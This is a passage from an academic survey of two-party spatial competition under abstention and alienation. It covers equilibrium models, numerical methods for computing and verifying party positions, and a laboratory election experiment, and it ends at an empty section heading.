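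A wider gap in turn raises turnout, because it gives more people a reason to vote. Wolf and Meir show this with a family of distributions of voting costs that range from mostly low to mostly high. If the parties stay at 1/4 and 3/4 as costs rise, turnout falls from 58% to 17%. If the parties adjust, they move apart and some voters come back, so turnout falls only from 54% to 25%.

There may be more than one equilibrium gap if responsiveness falls and then rises again as the stakes increase. One of Wolf and Meir's cost distributions has equilibria with gaps of 1/4 and 3/4 for the same voters.

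The weakest assumption is probably that voting costs are unrelated to political views. Wolf and Meir suggest that if committed voters at the extremes have lower voting costs, the flanks will be more responsive and the true gap between the parties wider than the model predicts. This follows from their balance condition only if the lower costs leave more of these voters close to abstaining. If most extreme voters would turn out regardless, as in Wang's examples, the flank is less responsive and the parties move closer together.

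### Alienation on top of indifference

Wolf and Meir add alienation by giving extra weight to a voter's distance from the nearer party. The advantage becomes

(distance to the other party) − (1 + a) · (distance to the nearer party)

where a measures the strength of alienation. A voter at distance d behind L now has an advantage of g − a · d, so the most extreme supporters are the first on the flank to stay home. L has a second reason to move outward, because it gets closer to these voters as well as further from R. Around the cut point, a zone opens up where nobody votes.

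With evenly spread voters and costs, the gap between the parties is (2 + a)/(4 + a). It rises from 0.5 without alienation to 0.6 when a is 1 and 0.75 when a is 4, and approaches the full length of the scale as a grows. Over the same three values of a, turnout falls from 37.5% to 32% to 22%, but lower turnout alone does not widen the gap. If there is no alienation and turnout is 32% because some people never vote, the gap is still 0.5.

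The effect is weaker when voters are concentrated near the center. In an electorate with a tall central peak, increasing a from 2 to 4 widens the gap only from 0.24 to 0.25. Wolf and Meir prove the general result only for evenly spread voters.

Alienation also changes how the gap affects turnout. When a is 1, turnout rises with the gap up to about 0.82 and then falls, because too many voters in the middle find both parties too far away. The parties' equilibrium gap is only 0.6, but if activists or primaries pushed them past 0.82, further divergence would reduce turnout.

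All this applies to parties that want votes and would otherwise meet at the median. Wolf and Meir contrast this case with a model by Llavador, in which parties care about policy and would like to be more extreme but hold back for fear of alienating voters.

### Parties that want a large margin

When everyone votes, maximizing votes is the same as maximizing the margin over the opponent. With abstention, the two differ. If L moves outward, the gap between the parties widens for R's supporters too, so more of them vote. Their votes reduce L's margin but not its vote total, so a party that maximizes only its own votes ignores them.

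Wolf and Meir assume that each party maximizes its own votes minus β times its opponent's, so a party maximizes only its own votes when β = 0 and its margin over its opponent when β = 1. The share of the electorate between the parties is then (1 − β)/2 if costs are evenly spread and there is no alienation. The table gives the gap between the parties when voters are also evenly spread.

| Alienation a | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β just below 1 |
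|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

In the top row, the median result holds again when the parties care only about the margin. Without alienation, it holds for every distribution of voters and costs. This version of the result is strange because the parties are identical and nobody votes. A party that moved away from the median would win some votes, but its opponent would win more.

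With alienation, the pure margin game has a range of equilibria when voters are evenly spread. If a is 1, any two positions between 1/3 and 2/3 form an equilibrium. If the parties also put a tiny weight on their own votes, they take positions at the two ends of this range, as in the right-hand column.

For other electorates, neither party gains from a small move away from the median if voter density peaks there. If the density dips there, placing both parties at the median is no longer an equilibrium, and there may be no pure-strategy equilibrium. Wolf and Meir prove this for an electorate that is thinnest in the middle and very dense at both ends, with a = 1 and evenly spread costs.

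The pure margin game is symmetric and zero-sum, so a pure-strategy equilibrium requires a position that no other position beats. A computer search found that every position on a fine grid loses to some other position by at least 0.8% of the electorate. Their proof extends this result to the whole line using a limit on how fast the margin can change between grid points. A similar proof rules out pure-strategy equilibria for every β of at least 0.917, but the search still found one at 0.90. Without alienation, the same electorate has a pure-strategy equilibrium for every β below 1, so the absence of an equilibrium requires both alienation and a strong concern with the margin.

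### When more partisans bring the parties together

Blumkin and Grossmann construct a case in which more partisans make the parties more likely to agree, although a party with more partisans might be expected to stay closer to them and widen the gap. A centre-left and a centre-right group of voters, who always vote, stand between the two groups of partisans. Each party can choose only four policies, which are the two ends of the line and the favourite policy of each middle group. Half of a party's partisans abstain if it adopts the nearer central policy, and three quarters abstain if it adopts the further one.

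Suppose 70% of the middle voters are centre-right, and each party has half as many partisans as there are middle voters. The median voter is then centre-right. No pure-strategy equilibrium exists. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, R chooses the centre-right policy 93% of the time and the right end otherwise, while L chooses the centre-right policy 29% of the time and the left end otherwise. Both parties choose the median voter's favourite policy at the same time in 27% of cases.

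If R's partisans increase by a fifth, the right end becomes more attractive to R. R keeps mixing only if L offsets this by choosing the centre-right policy more often, 43% of the time. R's probabilities do not change, and the chance that both parties adopt the median policy rises to 40%. If L's partisans increase instead, R moves to its own end more often and that chance falls to 20%. Extra partisans therefore make convergence more likely only when they belong to the party that the middle majority already leans toward.

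The surprising result depends on the parties mixing between policies. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, each party's probabilities must keep the other party indifferent, so a change in R's payoffs changes L's probabilities. If one middle group has a large enough majority, both parties choose its favourite policy for certain, and additional partisans can only disrupt this convergence. In Wang's pure-strategy equilibria, a party with a higher cost weight always moves toward its base. Blumkin and Grossmann interpret mixing as ambiguity, with different voters hearing different promises from the same party, which may describe campaigns better than a literal coin toss does.

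### A weaker party's retreat

A party can have reason to move toward its base even when everyone votes. In *The Race to the Base*, Bernhardt, Buisseret and Hidir (2018) study two parties that compete for seats in many districts. R starts out more popular, but popularity swings randomly after the parties choose their platforms. Parties value winning a majority, but they also value each seat they hold when they lose at least as much as each extra seat when they win.

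The next table applies their formulas to one set of values. The left–right scale runs from −1 to 1. The swing is measured in the same units as R's advantage and is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 3. A party with a minority of the seats gets a payoff equal to its seat share. A party with a majority gets 0.75, plus 0.9 times the amount by which its share exceeds one half. In voters' choices, platforms have a weight of 0.4 and party loyalty has a weight of 1.

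| R's initial advantage | L | R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.41 | −0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.70 | −0.56 | −0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.90 | −0.75 | −0.51 | 0.24 |

When the parties are almost equally popular, both compete for the median voter in the median district. As L falls behind, it is more likely to end up defending its own strongholds. A platform further to the left gives voters there more reason to stick with L despite R's popularity, so L moves left, giving up some of its chance of a majority to limit its losses. Once R has a large lead, it follows L to the left and tries to win L's moderate districts. The gap between the platforms is therefore widest when R's lead is intermediate.

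Bernhardt and colleagues see this pattern in the 2017 British election. Theresa May began far ahead and made 61% of her campaign visits to seats held by Labour, while Jeremy Corbyn made 42% of his visits to seats Labour had won by more than 20 points.

L's retreat depends on how the parties value seats and how far L can rely on its supporters. If a seat is worth the same in victory and in defeat, the two platforms coincide however far ahead R is. When R's advantage is 0.30, raising the weight on party loyalty from 1 to 1.2 moves L's position from −0.18 to −0.11. As in Wolf and Meir's model, a party can neglect a base that will vote for it anyway. A larger base and a more loyal one may therefore have opposite effects, so the effect of a "stronger" base is unclear without knowing which is meant.

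### Primaries

In the models so far, a party that would gain by moderating is free to do so. In *Mutual Party Extremism* (Welch, 2026), two candidates from each party choose positions on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3 and compete in a primary. The winners keep their positions in the general election. Voters support the nearest candidate and take part in that candidate's primary. Turnout depends only on alienation, which is the distance between a voter and that candidate. In the main example, turnout falls by a quarter with each step of distance, so 75% vote at one step and 56% at two.

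Suppose both left candidates stand at −2 and both right candidates at 2. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning the general election. A left candidate who moves to −1 would beat either opponent on the right, but must first win the primary. With equally many voters at every point, the rival at −2 gets 1 unit of votes from −2 and 0.75 from −3. The mover gets 1 unit from −1 and 0.75 from 0, so the primary is a tie. Moving therefore raises the candidate's chance of winning the general election from one in four to one in two, so the extreme positions are not an equilibrium.

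If the outer points hold even slightly more voters than the inner ones, such as 0.3% more at each end than at the centre, the rival at −2 wins the primary and the move fails. Welch calls this the primary trap. The same electorate also has equilibria with all four candidates at 0 and with the parties at ∓1, so the distribution of voters alone does not determine how extreme the candidates are. The centrist equilibrium disappears only when the voters are much more polarized, and positions of ∓3 become possible only when the centre is almost empty.

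The trap works only if the other party is extreme as well. An extreme nominee would lose the general election to a moderate opponent, so winning the primary would be worth nothing. A slight change in one half of the electorate can therefore move both parties. In one of Welch's examples, the electorate is strongly polarized, with the left party at −2 and the right party at 2. If the right half of the electorate becomes 1% less polarized, this equilibrium disappears. In one of the equilibria that replace it, the left party stands at 1 and the right party at 2. The left party can cross the centre because voters may vote in either primary, which closed primaries would prevent.

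This model adds a separate contest inside each party. If each party could instead pick its most electable candidate, positions as extreme as ∓3 would be viable only if there were almost no voters in the centre.

### Parties that swap sides

Alienation can even keep each party beyond the other's ideal point, as in Ray and Pai's equilibrium mentioned earlier. Their example has seven policies, numbered from left to right. Party A's ideal point is 3 and party B's is 5, but in equilibrium A stands at 6 and B at 2. The four voters' ideal points are 1, 2, 6 and 7. All four vote in this equilibrium, and the election is tied.

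If A returned to 3, the voters at 6 and 7 would stay home, and A would lose by two votes to none. At 5, A would keep the voter at 6 but not the one at 7, and would lose by two votes to one. A could also tie by joining B at 2, but in this example it prefers 6 to 2, even though 6 is three steps to the right of its ideal point and 2 is only one step to the left. B's preferences are the mirror image, so neither party moves.

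These preferences are peculiar because each party minds a short move away from its opponent's side more than a long move toward it. Ray and Pai prove that no such equilibrium exists if the parties agree on how any given move to the right compares with any given move to the left. Parties always agree on this if each dislikes equal moves in both directions equally, as with a quadratic penalty, even if one dislikes moving more strongly than the other. The swap therefore cannot occur in Ray and Pai's model with such parties.

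## Numerical simulation of party positions

For most electorates and cost curves, the equilibrium conditions have no closed-form solution, so the parties' positions have to be computed numerically. Solving the conditions takes a fraction of a second. Checking that neither party has a better position elsewhere on the line is harder, and several common methods omit this check.

### A procedure for Wang's model

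The conditions reduce to one unknown, q, the votes a party gains per unit of distance it moves inward. A program can find the equilibrium in six steps:

1. Compute the effective density h on a fine grid from −1 to 1, and add it up from the left to get the number of votes to the left of any point. Before including turnout, check that the area under the voter density is 1.
2. For each trial value of q between 0 and half the highest density, find the positions at which each party's marginal cost is q. With quadratic costs these are x_L = b_L + q/(2k_L) and x_R = b_R − q/(2k_R).
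3. Take the midpoint z of the two positions and compute e = h(z)/2 − q. Wherever e changes sign between two neighbouring trial values, halve the interval repeatedly until q is accurate enough.
4. Discard any solution that does not have L to the left of R. Add one more candidate, with both parties at the median of those who vote.
5. For each remaining pair, hold R fixed and compute L's payoff at every grid point. L gets the votes to the left of the cut point when it stands to the left of R, and the votes to the right of it when it stands to the right of R. Include the payoffs just to either side of R, then do the same for R with L fixed.
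6. Keep the pair if neither party can gain more than a small tolerance.

A program most easily goes wrong at step 5. If it copies Wang's payoff formulas, which don't account for leapfrogging, it will accept the pair ∓0.03 that failed earlier at k = 0.25.

If no pair remains and the scan in step 3 found every solution, the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. Linear programming can then find a mixed-strategy equilibrium on the grid, because adding each party's penalty to the other's payoff makes the game zero-sum.

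A cruder program could skip the equation and compare every pair of grid positions. This works for any model, including those in which turnout depends on the platforms, but the grid can create false equilibria. Suppose voters are evenly spread, there are no penalties, and the grid contains −0.05 and 0.05 but not the median at 0. The program would then wrongly identify −0.05 and 0.05 as an equilibrium pair, because neither party can choose a point in between.

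### What other searches can miss

In best-response iteration, the parties take turns, and each moves to its best position on the whole line given where the other stands. If the parties stop moving, they are in equilibrium, but they may never stop, even when an equilibrium exists.

A cycle does not prove that there is no equilibrium. Suppose everyone votes, voters are normally distributed with mean 0.15 and standard deviation 0.15, the bases are at ∓0.7 and k is 1.6. The procedure above finds an equilibrium at ∓0.45. But the voter density is very steep at the cut point, so if R stands 0.01 too far to the right, L's best response is about 0.05 too far to the right, and R's reply to that is about 0.024 too far to the left. Each round multiplies a small error by about 2.4, and the parties never settle. From a nearby start, they do settle if both move at once and each goes only halfway to its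 best response.

With gradient steps, each party uses only the slope of its payoff at its current position and takes a small step in the direction that raises the payoff. When the cost weights are equal, a step of the same size toward the other party gains either party the same votes, so these gains have no net effect on the cut point. The cut point then drifts to the midpoint of the two bases, and the parties settle at the positions given by the equilibrium conditions, whether or not those positions are an equilibrium.

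In the same electorate with k = 0.9, gradient steps lead to L at −0.25 and R at 0.25, even though this case has no pure-strategy equilibrium. L's payoff there is −0.022, which is lower than at any nearby position and lower than the 0.006 it would get at its base. L stays there only because its payoff is flat at that exact point, and if it drifts away, R's response brings it back. Gradient steps also cannot detect leapfrogging, because a party that moves in small steps never compares its position with one on the far side of its opponent.

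Random search can make longer jumps. Campbell and Ackland use the Metropolis method, which physicists developed to simulate particles. A party tries a random step and takes it if it wins more votes. If the step would lower its votes from V₁ to V₂, the party still takes it with probability

e^((V₂ − V₁)/T)

where T sets how volatile the parties are. Accepting some losses lets a party leave a minor peak in its payoff and find a higher one.

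The steps have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so long jumps are rare. In the earlier table for voters with a mean of 0.3, when k = 0.35, L gains by jumping from −0.22 to just past R's position at 0.22, but fewer than one trial step in a thousand would take it that far.

The volatility also leaves noise in the results. With two parties and evenly spread voters, the exact solution puts both parties at the centre. In Campbell and Ackland's runs, the parties' average distance from the centre is 0.07 if they may pass each other and 0.09 if they may not. Campbell and Ackland attribute this distance entirely to the random steps, but without the exact solution it would look like a slight divergence. They also distinguish a Nash equilibrium from a "static equilibrium", in which no party can gain by moving very slightly. A search with zero volatility and small steps can establish only a static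 equilibrium.

### Wang's three runs

Wang presents three simulations as graphs. In each, the electorate is symmetric around 0 and the parties stand on opposite sides of it. The numbers below come from solving the same equations. Once the density is scaled to have an area of 1, the search finds no better position for either party in any pair.

In the first run, the voter distribution is bell-shaped and the left and right parties have their bases at −0.7 and 0.7. The left party's cost weight is 0.6, while the right party's varies. Turnout rises from 50% at the centre to 100% at the ends.

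| k_R | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.506 | 0.409 |
| 0.6 | −0.505 | 0.505 |
| 1.0 | −0.506 | 0.583 |

R moves by 0.17 over this range, while L moves by less than 0.001. Wang uses the run to confirm a rule about the direction of L's response, but the response is so small that a slightly inaccurate solver could get its sign wrong. Leaving out turnout would cause a much larger error, because the positions at equal weights would then be ∓0.31 instead of ∓0.505.

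In the second run, a single-peaked electorate gradually splits into two camps centred on −0.5 and 0.5. L's base is at −0.7, with k = 0.3, and R's base is at 0.8, with k = 0.5.

| Share of the two-camp electorate | L | R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.51 | 0.68 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | −0.57 | 0.72 | 1.29 |
| 1 | −0.64 | 0.76 | 1.40 |

The parties move apart because the centre loses voters, as the rule about the density at the cut point implies. They stay close to their bases throughout, even when the cost weights are low, because only a quarter of the voters at the centre turn out.

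The third run is Wang's example of two peaks that draw the parties together. The bases are −0.7 and 0.6, the cost weights are 0.4 and 0.5, and the camps are centred on ∓0.3. However, the printed densities are not valid distributions, because the area under each should be 1 but is about 0.09 for the single-peaked density and about 1.29 for the two-peaked one. As the second replaces the first, the electorate therefore grows to about 15 times its original size. Wang's penalty does not scale with the number of voters, so this growth gives both parties more reason to leave their bases.

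| Electorate | Positions as printed | Gap | Positions after rescaling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | −0.69 and 0.59 | 1.27 | −0.53 and 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Two peaks | −0.48 and 0.42 | 0.90 | −0.53 and 0.46 | 0.99 |

Dividing each density by its area leaves only about 4% of the movement. The movement is still in the right direction, since the density at the cut point is about 0.75 with one peak and 0.79 with two. But the two electorates are almost the same for the parties. The earlier example, in which an evenly spread electorate gathers into two nearby camps, shows the effect much more clearly.

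### Parties that search for votes

The same search methods can also describe how parties behave. A real party tries out a platform, reads the polls and adjusts, because it does not know its whole payoff curve.

Kollman, Miller and Page (1992) built an early model of this kind in *Adaptive Parties in Spatial Elections*. Their parties know about voters only from polls and improve their platforms by trial and error. Some parties seek office and others pursue an ideology. Three search algorithms gave similar results, and Kollman et al. conclude that convergence does not depend much on how intelligent the parties are. In a complex issue space, however, an adapting party may fail to beat an incumbent who already has a good position.

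*Political Parties and Electoral Landscapes* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 1998) defines the electoral landscape as the votes a challenger would win at each possible platform, given the voters and the other party's position. When this landscape is rugged, with many separate peaks, parties that search locally still move toward moderate platforms but are less able to find them.

A deviation cost can produce a similar landscape on a single line. In the earlier example with two levels of voter density, suppose R stands at 0.625 and L starts at its base, taking small steps that raise its payoff. L stops at the lower of its two payoff peaks. An outside observer might conclude that L's activists are keeping it from moving further, even though a longer move would raise its payoff.

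Miller and Stadler, in *The Dynamics of Adaptive Parties under Spatial Voting*, study parties that move their platforms in the direction that increases their vote fastest. In their simple model, voters choose with some randomness, and the platforms reach the same stable equilibrium from any starting point. The randomness helps the search because it makes votes change smoothly when one party passes another. The result does not apply to Wang's model, where votes jump when this happens.

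### Turnout and activists

Campbell and Ackland's model has no deviation cost. Parties want votes, and two numbers determine how many votes each position is worth. The turnout weight τ sets how quickly voters lose interest in a distant party. If the nearer party is at distance d, the share who vote is

1 / (1 + d²)^τ

At τ = 1.5, for example, 72% of voters at a distance of 0.5 vote, and 35% of those at a distance of 1. The activist weight α multiplies the influence of a voter at point x by |x|^(2α), which can represent donations, campaign work or a habit of voting. At α = 1.5, a voter at 0.5 has an eighth as much influence as a voter at the end of the scale, and a voter at the centre has no influence.

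For two parties and evenly spread voters, these formulas give an exact answer to compare with the simulations. Suppose L stands at distance p from the centre, R is its mirror image and there are no activists. If L takes a small step inward, its voters at the far edge become less likely to vote, while it wins some voters at the cut point. At the best position

turnout at the far edge = half of the turnout at the cut point

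Each party is a distance 1 − p from the edge and p from the cut point. When both parties are at the centre, turnout at the edge is 1/2^τ, so the parties stay at the centre if τ is at most 1. If τ is greater than 1, they move apart, but never beyond the midpoint of their own half. The next table adds activists.

| τ | α | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | both at 0 |
| 1 | 0 | both at 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | ∓0.20 |
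| 2 | 0 | ∓0.28 |
| 0 | 1.5 | both at 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | ∓0.81 |

Activists alone do not separate the parties, because everyone still supports the nearer one and the weighted median is still 0. Abstention alone separates them slightly, and the two together push them almost to the ends of the line. With activists, the voters near the cut point have almost no influence, so neither party gains much by competing for them. Abstention gives each party a reason to stand close to its most influential supporters.

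Campbell and Ackland find the same interaction in electorates with a sharp central peak, where the two forces together polarize the parties by more than the sum of their separate effects. They also report that activists have a small effect without abstention. With two parties on a line, activists alone cannot change the equilibrium, so the random search is a more likely cause. A party that drifts away from a centre with hardly any votes loses very little, and the search is slow to bring it back.

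When voters cluster in the middle, abstention has less effect, because there are too few votes at the edges to make up for those lost in the centre. If voters are extremely reluctant to support a distant party, the parties move closer together again, because each can attract only voters very near its own position, and most voters are in the middle.

Campbell and Ackland also compare average turnout with party polarization in 85 countries between 1993 and 2020. Polarization is slightly higher where turnout is lower, with a correlation of −0.22. Differences in turnout account for only about 5% of the variation in polarization, and the correlation does not show whether abstention polarizes parties or polarized parties discourage people from voting.

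### Abstention and two camps of voters

In the published version of *Polarization, Abstention, and the Median Voter Theorem*, Jones, Sirianni and Fu (2022) model two threats to the parties, abstention and the loss of extreme voters to a third party. Positions run from 0 to 1. Each voter chooses between the two main candidates, a third party and staying home, with probabilities proportional to each option's appeal. A candidate's appeal falls with distance from the voter, staying home appeals most to voters who are equally far from both candidates, and third parties appeal most to voters near the ends of the scale.

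With the main set of parameters and the candidates at 0.3 and 0.7, a voter at 0.5 stays home 36% of the time. A voter at 0.1 votes for the nearer candidate 44% of the time, stays home 32%, chooses a third party 20% and votes for the further candidate 5%.

A simpler version of the model shows what moves the candidates. Everyone votes for the nearest of four positions, which are the two candidates and two fixed third parties at 0 and 1. If the left candidate stands at b and the right one at r, the left candidate wins the voters between b/2 and (b + r)/2. A step to the right gains voters at the second boundary and loses equally many to the third party at the first boundary if the density is the same at both. The condition for both candidates is therefore

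f(b/2) = f((b + r)/2) = f((r + 1)/2)

where f is the density of voters. If the electorate consists of two equal camps with a standard deviation of σ each, both candidates stand at the median until the distance between the centres of the camps reaches about

1/4 + 8σ² · ln 2

For σ = 0.1 this is 0.31. Between 0.31 and about 0.39, the candidates take different positions between the two centres. Beyond 0.39, each candidate is more extreme than the centre of its own camp, so a small change in the electorate can move the candidates from agreement to extremism.

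The candidates in this model move by gradient steps, which can miss a gain from leapfrogging, or jumping past the opponent, so the result needs a check for this. With the camps 0.35 apart, the conditions put the candidates at 0.39 and 0.61, and each wins about 45% of the vote. If the left candidate jumped to just past its opponent, it would win less than a third of the vote, so in this case the search has found a real equilibrium.

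The full model also produces a gap between the candidates when it uses two American opinion distributions. Survey data from 2017 have a median of 0.42, and the candidates settle at about 0.25 and 0.51. An estimate based on Twitter users has a median of 0.57, and the candidates settle at 0.20 and 0.65. The left candidate is much further from the median in the second case because a distinct group of voters stands far to the left. These positions are illustrations rather than estimates of where American parties should stand, because the model's parameters produce plausible-looking behaviour but were not fitted to data on abstention or third-party voting.

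### What a computation can prove

A finite grid of positions can support a proof about the whole line if there is a limit on how fast the payoffs change. If a party's payoff changes by at most B per unit of distance and the grid points are s apart, its best payoff on the line exceeds its best payoff on the grid by at most Bs/2, because no position is more than s/2 from a grid point.

The payoff jumps where the parties meet, so the two sides of the opponent need separate treatment. In Wang's first run with equal weights, B is about 2.3 on each side. The grid points are 0.001 apart, so any gain that the search in step 5 misses is at most about 0.1% of the electorate.

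*Computing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in a Two-Party Policy Competition* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. In its game, a voter's benefit from a policy depends on the policy's direction and strength rather than its distance from the voter's ideal. Each party wants to maximize the expected benefit to its supporters, and a policy that benefits voters more overall is more likely to win.

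The game has a pure-strategy equilibrium, which an algorithm can approximate to within a given tolerance ε. The algorithm chooses a fine enough grid of positions for that tolerance, lists each party's nearly best replies to every grid position of the other, and searches for a pair of positions that are nearly best replies to each other. It always finds a pair from which neither party can gain more than ε by moving alone. The running time grows only slightly faster than 1/ε, so making ε ten times smaller makes the algorithm take a little over ten times as long.

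Lin and colleagues also tested gradient steps on the same game, with 10,000 runs for each of two types of electorate. All the runs settled within 4,000 steps, and about 93% ended at an approximate equilibrium. In the rest, a party could still gain by moving to another point on a coarse grid. Different starting points could lead to different final positions for the same voters. Gradient steps are therefore a good way to find candidate equilibria, but each candidate still needs to be checked.

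An approximate equilibrium need not be close to an exact one. In the example with two levels of density, a program with a tolerance of 1% of the electorate would accept the pair −0.45 and 0.525 as an equilibrium, although the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium.

Proving that no equilibrium exists is harder because the proof has to rule out every pair of positions. In Wang's model, the equilibrium conditions leave only a few candidates, each of which can be eliminated by finding one profitable deviation. Wolf and Meir's model with alienation and competition for the margin does not allow the candidates to be narrowed down this way, so *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* covers the whole square of possible pairs.

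For each pair on a grid of 2,401 by 2,401 positions, the program computes the larger of the two parties' possible gains from moving. Within a grid cell, this gain differs from its value at the centre by at most 4.5 times the side of the cell. If the gain at the centre is larger than that, no pair in the cell is an equilibrium. The program examines the undecided cells again on grids 16 and 64 times finer.

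The same argument extends the proof from one value of β, the weight on the opponent's votes, to a short interval around it. A chain of 65 overlapping intervals covers most of the theorem's range, and separate proofs cover the rest up to β = 1. Below the bound of 0.917 given earlier, the possible gains become too small to detect on the finest grid. A numerical search suggests that equilibria disappear between β = 0.908 and β = 0.909.

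Such a proof also depends on accurate vote counts. In this example, the density of voters rises without limit at both ends of the scale, so a standard integration rule that samples the endpoints can be arbitrarily wrong. For one pair of positions, the true margin is −0.03 of the electorate, but the trapezoid rule with 1,000 cells gives +79, which is obviously wrong because no margin can exceed 1. Naive integration also gave 38.7% instead of 0.8% for the margin by which even the best position loses. This error, a factor of 47, is harder to notice because 38.7% is a possible election result.

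## Laboratory elections

Analysts have to estimate a real party's ideal point, its office rent and its beliefs about the median voter. If the party's position differs from a model's prediction, the model may be wrong or the estimates may be poor. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets these values by paying subjects, and can therefore calculate the predicted positions exactly.

The first laboratory elections tested the median voter result with candidates who earned money only by winning. Drouvelis and colleagues report that these candidates converged on the median whether or not they had full information about ideal points and payoffs. Their own experiment tests the theory described earlier, in which candidates value both policy and office.

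### A post office on the high street

In spring 2010, 156 students at the University of York played the game in 78 fixed pairs. The two students in each pair were rival candidates in a town choosing where on its high street to put a new post office. Each proposed a location, which could be any whole number from 0 to 100. Simulated voters, spread evenly along the street, tended to vote for the nearer proposal, and the town built the post office where the winner had proposed.

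Each candidate received 900 points, minus 10 for every step between the post office and the candidate's ideal point, no matter who had proposed the site. The winner also received an office rent. A rent of 10 in the table below was worth 100 points, as much as having the post office ten steps closer.

A candidate's actual vote share could differ from the expected share by up to w percentage points in either direction, with every value equally likely. About 1% of the voters were at each step, so this is equivalent to a median voter who may be anywhere within w steps of 50. The formulas for policy-motivated parties therefore give the predicted positions.

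Each pair played 60 elections and swapped roles after 30. Before choosing, a player could type any two positions into a calculator and see the expected payoff. The table compares the predictions with the average positions in the last ten elections, which Drouvelis and colleagues report in their online appendix.

| Treatment | w | Ideal points | Rents of L and R | Predicted positions | Observed averages |
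|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 10 and 90 | 10 and 10 | 50 and 50 | 48.6 and 51.2 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 and 90 | 10 and 10 | 40 and 60 | 40.0 and 59.0 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 and 90 | 40 and 40 | 50 and 50 | 49.6 and 49.4 |
| 4 | 15 | 34 and 66 | 10 and 10 | 40 and 60 | 40.2 and 60.5 |
| 5 | 35 | 10 and 90 | 10 and 10 | 20 and 80 | 21.8 and 80.3 |
| 6 | 15 | 10 and 90 | 90 and 10 | random, 52–59 and 52–60 | 55.1 and 59.6 |
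| 7 | 35 | 10 and 90 | 90 and 10 | 60 and 80 | 55.7 and 76.3 |

The median positions converged to the predicted values in all six treatments with a pure-strategy equilibrium. In treatment 6, where the equilibrium is mixed, the medians settled at 55 and 60, compared with predicted medians of 52 and 60.

### One change at a time

Several treatments differ in only one respect, so comparing them tests the comparative statics directly. As w rises from 2.5 to 15 and then to 35, the predicted gap grows from 0 to 20 and then to 60. The observed gaps in the last ten elections were 2.6, 19.0 and 58.5. With w at 15, raising both rents from 10 to 40 almost eliminated the gap, which was predicted to be 20 at the lower rents.

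The least intuitive prediction is that moving the ideal points from 10 and 90 to 34 and 66 does not affect equilibrium positions. The average positions in these two treatments ended within 1.5 steps of each other, and statistical tests showed no difference at any stage.

This last result depends on how the experimenters paid people. The payment fell by the same amount with each step of distance, and ideal points drop out of the formulas when losses are linear in this way. If the payment had fallen with the square of the distance and there had been no rents, the candidates would have stood 10.9 steps from the centre with the wide ideal points and 7.7 with the narrow ones. The experiment confirms that people respond correctly to linear losses, but politicians' losses may not be linear.

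When w is 35, raising only L's rent from 10 to 90 should move L across the centre from 20 to 60 and leave R at 80. L crossed the centre but stopped slightly short of 60. R moved about four steps inward, a small but statistically significant shift over the second half of the experiment.

R's average payoff over all 60 elections also rose, from 554 points to 630, although its own rent had not changed. The increase came from L's move, which brought the post office closer to R's ideal point. The theory predicted a rise from 550 to 664.

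### Learning with a calculator

People learned most in the first ten elections, when they also used the calculator most. In treatment 2, the average distance from the predicted position was 5.9 steps in those elections, 2.0 in the next ten and 0.7 in the last ten. Much of what people learned in one role carried over to the other. In every treatment except the first, they were significantly closer to the prediction just after swapping roles than they had been at the start.

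Very little money was at stake near the equilibrium. In treatment 2, a candidate five steps too close to the centre lost an expected 4 points per election, or about 15 pence over 60 elections, out of average earnings of £19.80. Such small losses are hard to learn from when luck decides many elections, so candidates probably relied heavily on the calculator to find the equilibrium positions. It may also have helped that every predicted position in the pure-strategy treatments is a multiple of ten.

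Drouvelis and colleagues point out that the calculator only reported payoffs and never recommended a position, but they would like to see designs that convey the payoffs differently. The experiment shows that people can learn these equilibria when they can look up the payoffs with a calculator, which party strategists do not have. It cannot show whether real parties have such payoffs.

Keeping the pairs fixed gave the players a chance to collude, but with equal rents they had nothing to gain from it. As long as the post office stood between the two ideal points, every point one candidate gained was a point the other lost. With unequal rents, a pair could have earned more by letting the candidate with the high rent win both before and after the swap. There is no sign of this in the averages, since the pairs' combined earnings in treatments 6 and 7 were slightly below the equilibrium level.

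### Where the positions missed

In the two treatments where theory predicts convergence, L players tended to stay to the left of R players. With rents of 40, the difference disappeared in the second half of the elections. With w at 2.5, it shrank but persisted, and over all 60 elections L players averaged 47.5 and R players 53.5. One of the 13 pairs, which averaged 34 and 67, accounts for more than a third of that gap.

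The direction of these errors makes sense because a party loses fewer points by erring toward its own ideal point than away from it. If R is at 50 in treatment 1, L's expected loss is 6 points at 49 and 14 points at 51.

The results fit the predictions less well in treatment 7, where both candidates are predicted to stand on R's side of the centre. Many players stayed closer to the centre than that. In the second half, only 4 of the 15 pairs had average positions within one step of both predictions, compared with 8 of 10 in treatment 2. Drouvelis and colleagues leave open whether the fit is worse because both predicted positions are on the same side or merely because they are not symmetric.

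The choice of parameters may also be to blame. With these rents, a one-sided equilibrium exists only if w is at least 35, which is exactly the value used in the treatment. R can move from 80 to 59, just to the left of L, and lose only 7 of its expected 664 points. If L suspects that R may do this, L has a reason to stay closer to the centre. A treatment with slightly more uncertainty would have been a fairer test.

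In treatment 6, the computed equilibrium puts R at 60 in 82% of elections. It puts L at 52 in 55% of elections and beyond 54 in only 11%. The L players' median position settled at 55, so about half of them were further out than the equilibrium would usually put them.

With ten players in each role, a test on a single election rejects the predicted distribution for L in 34 of the 60 elections and for R in 5. Tests on longer stretches of elections always reject both distributions. But the errors are small, and in the last ten elections players would typically have had to move about two steps to match the predictions. Drouvelis and colleagues do not claim that anyone deliberately randomized, because each player entered just one position per election.

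They also tried a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. It fitted the data only marginally better than Nash equilibrium, and the level of error had to be very different in each treatment.

### Do candidates enjoy winning for its own sake?

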